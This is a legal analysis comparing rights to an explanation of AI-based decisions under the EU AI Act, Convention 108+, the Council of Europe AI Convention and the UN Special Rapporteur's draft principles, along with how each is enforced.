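Anyone with reason to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Obligations regarding other AI systems* that the authority takes complaints into account in its surveillance work. A GDPR complaint is stronger, because a data protection authority must investigate it to an appropriate extent and the complainant can challenge the authority's handling of it in court. Article 85 does not guarantee the applicant a ruling on her own case, but it leaves other remedies open, so she could try suing the employer for the explanation.

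The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 86. Article 99 lists the duties whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes Articles 26 and 50 but not Article 86, and the 2026 amendment did not add it. Once Article 26 applies, an employer will risk this fine for hiding its use of ranking software but not for refusing to explain a rejection. National law may well penalise that refusal, because Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act by an operator.

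The 2026 amendment created an exception that lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, fine companies under its exclusive supervision for breaching any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. That supervision mainly covers systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose AI model, and it covers deployers only if they belong to the same business as the provider. An AI developer that used its own model to rank its job applicants could therefore face an EU fine for refusing to explain a decision. The penalty for an ordinary employer that bought the same software would depend on national law.

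*The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, sees innovative potential in Article 86 but criticises its structural weaknesses, particularly in enforceability and accountability. The rules on complaints and fines support this criticism. People must know about the right, request an explanation, and perhaps sue to get one, so the right will mostly help those with time and legal advice.

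Supporters value the right to an explanation mainly because it helps people seek redress. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations should help consumers recognise violations of their rights and complain about them. It wants EU guidelines that would require deployers to offer explanations proactively. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center wrote for Austria's social affairs ministry, treats an explanation as a prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court.

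This is a good argument even if the penalties stay weak. If an applicant learns from an Article 86 explanation that software marked her down for a career break to care for a child, she may have a sex discrimination claim, with the explanation as evidence and separate remedies under discrimination law.

### How this compares with Brian Nougrères's principles

AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal gave no individual rights to people affected by AI. The European Parliament added a right to explanation in its negotiating position, which it adopted on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Parliament's draft Article 68c resembled the present Article 86 but also required deployers to explain the related input data.

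Brian Nougrères presented her report on explainability to the General Assembly a few months later. She drew on the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI and the data protection authorities' 2021 opinion on the draft Act, but did not discuss Parliament's amendment. The amendment would have helped her case, because Parliament had just endorsed a right that covered more than solely automated decisions.

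Brian Nougrères's principles apply wherever someone processes personal data, however low the risk, while Article 86 of the AI Act covers only decisions based on AI systems listed in Annex III. Suppose a clerk sets a driver's car insurance premium on the advice of an AI system. Principle 13 of her 2024 draft would entitle the driver to an explanation, but Article 86 would not, because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

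Unlike her principles, the Act also covers systems that process no personal data. For example, a chatbot must identify itself as AI even to an anonymous visitor. This wider scope makes little difference to Article 86, because a decision about a particular person almost always uses data about that person.

The main difference for the job applicant is that Principle 13 would entitle her to a complete account of both the data and the process with a single request. Under EU law she would need two requests, one under the GDPR for the data and another under Article 86 of the AI Act for the main elements of the decision.

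## What do the Council of Europe treaties and the UN mandate ask of states, and who enforces them?

Convention 108+ would require states to let people learn the reasoning behind data processing when its results affect them, even if a human makes the final decision. In June 2026 it still needed four more ratifications to enter into force. The Council of Europe's AI Convention requires less and leaves states more choice. The UN Special Rapporteur can only try to persuade states. None of the three provides an international body that can order a lender to explain a refusal to a borrower.

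### The right to know the reasoning

Article 9(1)(a) of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, unless the decision-maker takes their views into consideration. According to the treaty's explanatory report, a person should be able to show that her data may be inaccurate before anyone uses it, or that a profile does not fit her situation. The report's examples include software that by itself refuses a social benefit or assesses someone's credit. Under Article 9(2), the right does not apply if a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.

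Article 9(1)(c) lets people obtain, on request, "knowledge of the reasoning underlying data processing" when the results are applied to them. Under the explanatory report, a lender that uses credit scoring should disclose the logic that led to a "yes" or "no", "and not simply information on the decision itself". The report does not bind states by itself, but it forms part of the context for interpreting the treaty because the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, endorsed it.

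This right does not depend on whether the decision was solely automated or had a significant effect. If software ranked a job applicant 41st, the applicant could ask why, even if a manager read every application. Article 9(2) does not limit this right either, so if a welfare agency's software stopped a payment under a statute, the claimant could still ask for the reasoning. Principle 11 of Brian Nougrères's 2024 draft would not guarantee the claimant that right.

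However, the reasoning behind the data processing may differ from the reasoning behind the decision. The employer would have to explain the ranking, but perhaps not why the manager preferred someone else. The applicant could argue that the manager also processed her data, because the treaty's definition includes manual work on structured files. That argument is uncertain, since the explanatory report concentrates on algorithms.

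Article 8 requires controllers to proactively provide "any necessary additional information" that makes processing fair and transparent. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives the reasoning behind the processing as an example. Brian Nougrères's 2022 table of notice duties lists a duty to explain automated logic only under the GDPR, so it understates what the treaty requires.

Article 11 allows exceptions to both articles for purposes such as national security, criminal investigations and the rights of others. Each exception must be provided for by law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. A fraud investigator could therefore keep some reasons secret. A company might invoke the rights of others to protect a trade secret, but a law that always put trade secrets first would probably not be proportionate.

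### Four ratifications short

In May 2018, the Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol that creates Convention 108+ and urged states to bring it into force within three years of its opening for signature. That deadline passed in October 2021. By September 2024, 31 parties to the original convention had ratified the protocol, and it needed seven more ratifications to enter into force, according to the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the First Round of Evaluation under Convention 108+*.

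The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* records that Greece and Monaco followed in March 2025 and Moldova in May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) gives a total of 34 ratifications as of June 2026, of the 38 required. Once the protocol reaches that number, it will bind only the states that have ratified it.

Twelve states had signed but not ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Seven are EU members: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. The others are Cabo Verde, Norway, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and Russia, whose signature has counted as suspended since March 2022. Ratification by the seven EU members would be enough to bring the treaty into force. Their residents would gain relatively little because they already have the GDPR, although the treaty would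 also cover partly automated decisions.

Until then, the 1981 convention remains in force. It lets people access their data and correct errors, but it doesn't give them a right to know the reasoning behind the processing of that data. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have declared that they will apply the new protocol provisionally, but all five already apply the GDPR.

Others may still have the right despite the delay, because Article 4 requires states to put the treaty's guarantees into national law by the time they ratify. Argentina and Mauritius have both ratified, so a borrower there may already be able to ask for the reasoning under national law. But no international obligation stops her government from repealing that law.

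### Who would enforce Convention 108+?

Enforcement would mainly be national. Each state must provide sanctions and remedies and have an independent supervisory authority that can investigate, handle complaints and issue decisions. The authority may also impose administrative sanctions, but the treaty sets no minimum fine. A person living in one member state can request an explanation from a controller in another through her own country's authority. For example, a woman in Montevideo refused by an Argentine lender could go through the Uruguayan authority.

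A committee of the parties would check whether states comply. The Council of Europe's secretariat proposes to begin with a general review of all 38 ratifying parties, using a questionnaire, national laws, court decisions and information about the resources of supervisory authorities. The review could reveal that a state has copied Article 9 into its law but given its supervisory authority no staff to enforce it.

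If the committee finds that a state is not complying, it can only recommend measures. These decisions need a four-fifths majority, and the state under review cannot vote. They also need a majority of the parties outside any regional integration organisation that has joined the treaty, so if the EU joined, its members could not decide alone. A state may by law exempt its national security and defence activities from parts of this review, but it must keep independent and effective domestic supervision of them.

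Individuals cannot take their cases to the committee. They can apply to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts, but that court rules on the European Convention on Human Rights. It can use data protection treaties to interpret the right to private life, but it cannot enforce Article 9 directly.

The committee can also issue guidance. The Council of Europe reported that in June 2026 the existing committee for the 1981 convention was discussing draft guidelines on large language models. National authorities could use such guidelines to decide what counts as "reasoning" when a controller uses a model it cannot fully explain.

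### The AI Convention leaves more to states

The Council of Europe opened its AI Convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Ten signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed that day. A signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty's duties. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

Article 8 obliges states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks, including ways to identify AI-generated content. It gives individuals no right to reasons. Under Article 15, states must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human, as appropriate for the context. This is weaker than the similar chatbot rule in the EU AI Act because it only requires states to try.

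Article 14, on remedies, comes closest to a right to an explanation. States must take measures to ensure that people have enough information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" them. Like Brian Nougrères's principles, the article covers decisions that an official makes after consulting the software, and its standard for the information is whether a person could use it to object.

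But the same article requires states to give the information to affected people only "where appropriate and applicable". It also ties the duty to provide remedies to each state's existing international obligations and legal system. A government could therefore argue that it has complied by giving the documentation to a regulator, which would then examine the claimant's complaint. The claimant could reply that she cannot use information she has never seen to contest a decision. Her reading fits the purpose of the article better, but the government's is also plausible given the wording.

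The treaty also treats the public and private sectors differently. States must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare its choice and can change it later. Someone whose benefits were stopped by a welfare agency would therefore have a firmer position than someone refused a loan by a bank. Principle 11 of the 2024 draft, by contrast, is weaker for people affected by public authorities' decisions.

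States need not apply the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international human rights law. National defence is outside the treaty's scope. These exclusions are broader than the exceptions in Convention 108+, because a government relying on them does not have to show that withholding a particular explanation is necessary and proportionate.

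Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably. It cannot fine a state or decide an individual's case. Each party must also have an independent national mechanism to oversee compliance, but can decide how to design it.

### What can the Special Rapporteur do?

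Brian Nougrères's main tools are reports, country visits and letters. She can visit a country officially only if its government invites her. According to her visit report for the United Nations, she sought an invitation from Mauritius because of its strict data protection system and hoped to find practices that other African countries might adopt. She has also reported on a visit to Australia (Brian Nougrères, 2025, *Visit to Australia*).

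A visit can reveal problems that are not apparent from the statute. *The Global Privacy Gap* (MacPhail, 2026) recounts that in Mongolia she welcomed a new data protection law but found that institutions lacked the capacity and money to enforce privacy protections. A right to an explanation would be of little use there if nobody could investigate a refusal to give one. However, she needs an invitation to visit, so governments with the most to hide can keep her out.

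She can also write to governments and companies about alleged violations and ask for a response. The UN publishes these letters and any replies. If a welfare agency refused to explain an automated decision, such a letter could embarrass the government into reconsidering. But she cannot fine the agency, compensate the claimant or order the agency to answer, and a government that ignores her faces no penalty.

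Brian Nougrères cannot compel states to protect privacy, but Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds more than 170 states, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with it. The article does not mention explanations. She can argue that an unexplained decision based on personal data is arbitrary, and a court might agree, but her reports do not amend the treaty to require explanations.

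### What happened to the 2024 draft?

In July 2024 Brian Nougrères submitted her draft to the General Assembly. It would not have been binding even if adopted, and principle 21 relies on national authorities to supervise compliance and punish violations.

Five months later, the UN General Assembly adopted its regular resolution on digital privacy, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2024), resolution 79/175. The Assembly recalled the 1990 guidelines but did not amend them. It also took note of a list of the Special Rapporteur's reports, which includes the 2023 report on explainability but not the 2024 draft. The omission may be a misprint, because the list contains A/79/193 and the draft's number is A/79/173.

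One paragraph of the resolution's preamble is nevertheless so close to a passage in her 2024 report that the drafters almost certainly worked from her text. Both say that transparency and explainability build trust in AI, help protect human rights, and allow people to be informed in a "timely, comprehensive, simple and clear manner" about how AI uses their data.

Brian Nougrères wanted people to know "the specific reasons why they have been affected". The UN General Assembly changed this to "the specific reasons behind such use", meaning the use of their personal information. A bank could satisfy the Assembly's wording by telling applicants that it uses AI to process loans faster, but Brian Nougrères's wording would require it to tell a rejected applicant why AI had affected them. The Assembly also left out her next sentence, which linked explanations to due process and the right to a defence.

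The Assembly thus endorsed the word "explainability" but gave it a meaning closer to transparency. It also put the paragraph in the preamble, which contains no requests to states. In the operative part, which does contain requests, the Assembly adopted much of her recommendation on digital literacy, encouraging states and companies to help citizens understand AI, transparency and explainability. It did not adopt her recommendation that states write explainability into their laws, although it asked them to *consider* adopting or maintaining data protection legislation. It also called on companies to build respect for privacy into automated decision-making and to provide compensation for human rights abuses.

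This was still a modest advance on October 2023, when the UN Human Rights Council's *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023) affirmed that organisations must process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". The German Mission to the UN's *Statement by Germany on the United Nations General Assembly Third Committee Resolution* (2024) highlighted the AI language among the Assembly's new paragraphs. Brazil and Germany led the negotiations and secured consensus, according to Access Now's *Oral Statement Informal Meeting of the UNGA Third Committee Feb 6 2025* (2025). The need for consensus may help explain why the explainability paragraph is so undemanding.

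The UN General Assembly decided to return to digital privacy at its eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026. The draft was still a proposal in March 2026, when the Government of the Netherlands welcomed Brian Nougrères's recommendation to update international guidelines in its *Interactive dialogue special rapporteur on the right to privacy*.

### Companies without a local office

In her March 2026 report, Brian Nougrères argued that international rules mainly cover transfers, in which an organisation in one country sends personal data to another. She said they often miss direct collection, in which a foreign company gathers data online from people in a country where it has no office, so the regulator has no local sender to pursue. She recommended a binding treaty and national laws that also apply to companies abroad, CADE reported.

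A right to an explanation can also be hard to enforce across borders. Suppose an app run from another continent refuses a woman a loan. Her country may give her a right to reasons, but her regulator cannot easily enforce it against a company with no staff or assets there. A law that applies abroad would require the company to give her reasons. A treaty could also oblige the company's home country to help her get them.

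States disagreed about the remedy when they debated the report at the Human Rights Council. According to MacPhail, China and Ecuador supported a new binding instrument, as does MacPhail's own organisation, the Geneva International Centre for Justice. The African Group recalled that Article 17 of the Covenant already protects privacy. In *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* (2026), the European Union acknowledged that cross-border collection could create loopholes and expressed appreciation for Brian Nougrères's ideas.

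Estonia spoke for eight Nordic and Baltic countries in NB8's *Interactive Dialogue with the SR on the right to privacy* (2026). The countries agreed, in nearly the same words as principle 23 of the 2024 draft, that a company's absence from a country should not lead to impunity. They also cited the Council of Europe's data protection convention as a relevant binding instrument.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, since countries outside Europe can join that convention and several have. It would be more persuasive if all eight Nordic and Baltic countries had ratified the modernised version, Convention 108+. Estonia, Finland, Iceland and Lithuania had done so by June 2026, but Denmark, Latvia, Norway and Sweden had not. Ratification by the remaining four would be exactly enough to bring Convention 108+ into force.

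### Does it matter that the principles are not binding?

Brian Nougrères argues that non-binding texts can still shape the law. She wrote in 2024 that governments had incorporated the 1990 guidelines into domestic rules and that judges had cited them, though she gave no examples there. The history of Convention 108+ offers some support, since its drafters took the guidelines into account along with other international texts, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. But the right to know the reasoning must have come from elsewhere, because the guidelines don't include it.

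Brian Nougrères went further in 2022, arguing that data protection principles are more than "mere recommendations" because they are a structural part of legal systems. Courts do use principles to interpret statutes and fill gaps. This works better for principles that a country's law already contains, such as the requirement to have a legitimate purpose, than for explainability, which many laws do not contain. A judge in a country whose law lacks it could cite her report as a persuasive argument but would not have to follow it.

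Similar wording in later laws and judgments is weak evidence of her influence. The CJEU's 2025 ruling on credit scoring resembles her due process argument, but the court based its decision on the GDPR. A judgment that cites her, or a legislature's record that it used her draft, would be better evidence. Resolution 79/175 is the clearest sign of her influence so far, because it repeats whole phrases of hers.

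Speed is the best argument for her approach. Convention 108+ was still not in force eight years after its adoption, while the General Assembly took up part of her language within five months. But the Assembly removed the part about telling people why a decision went against them. National legislatures could restore it without waiting for the UN.
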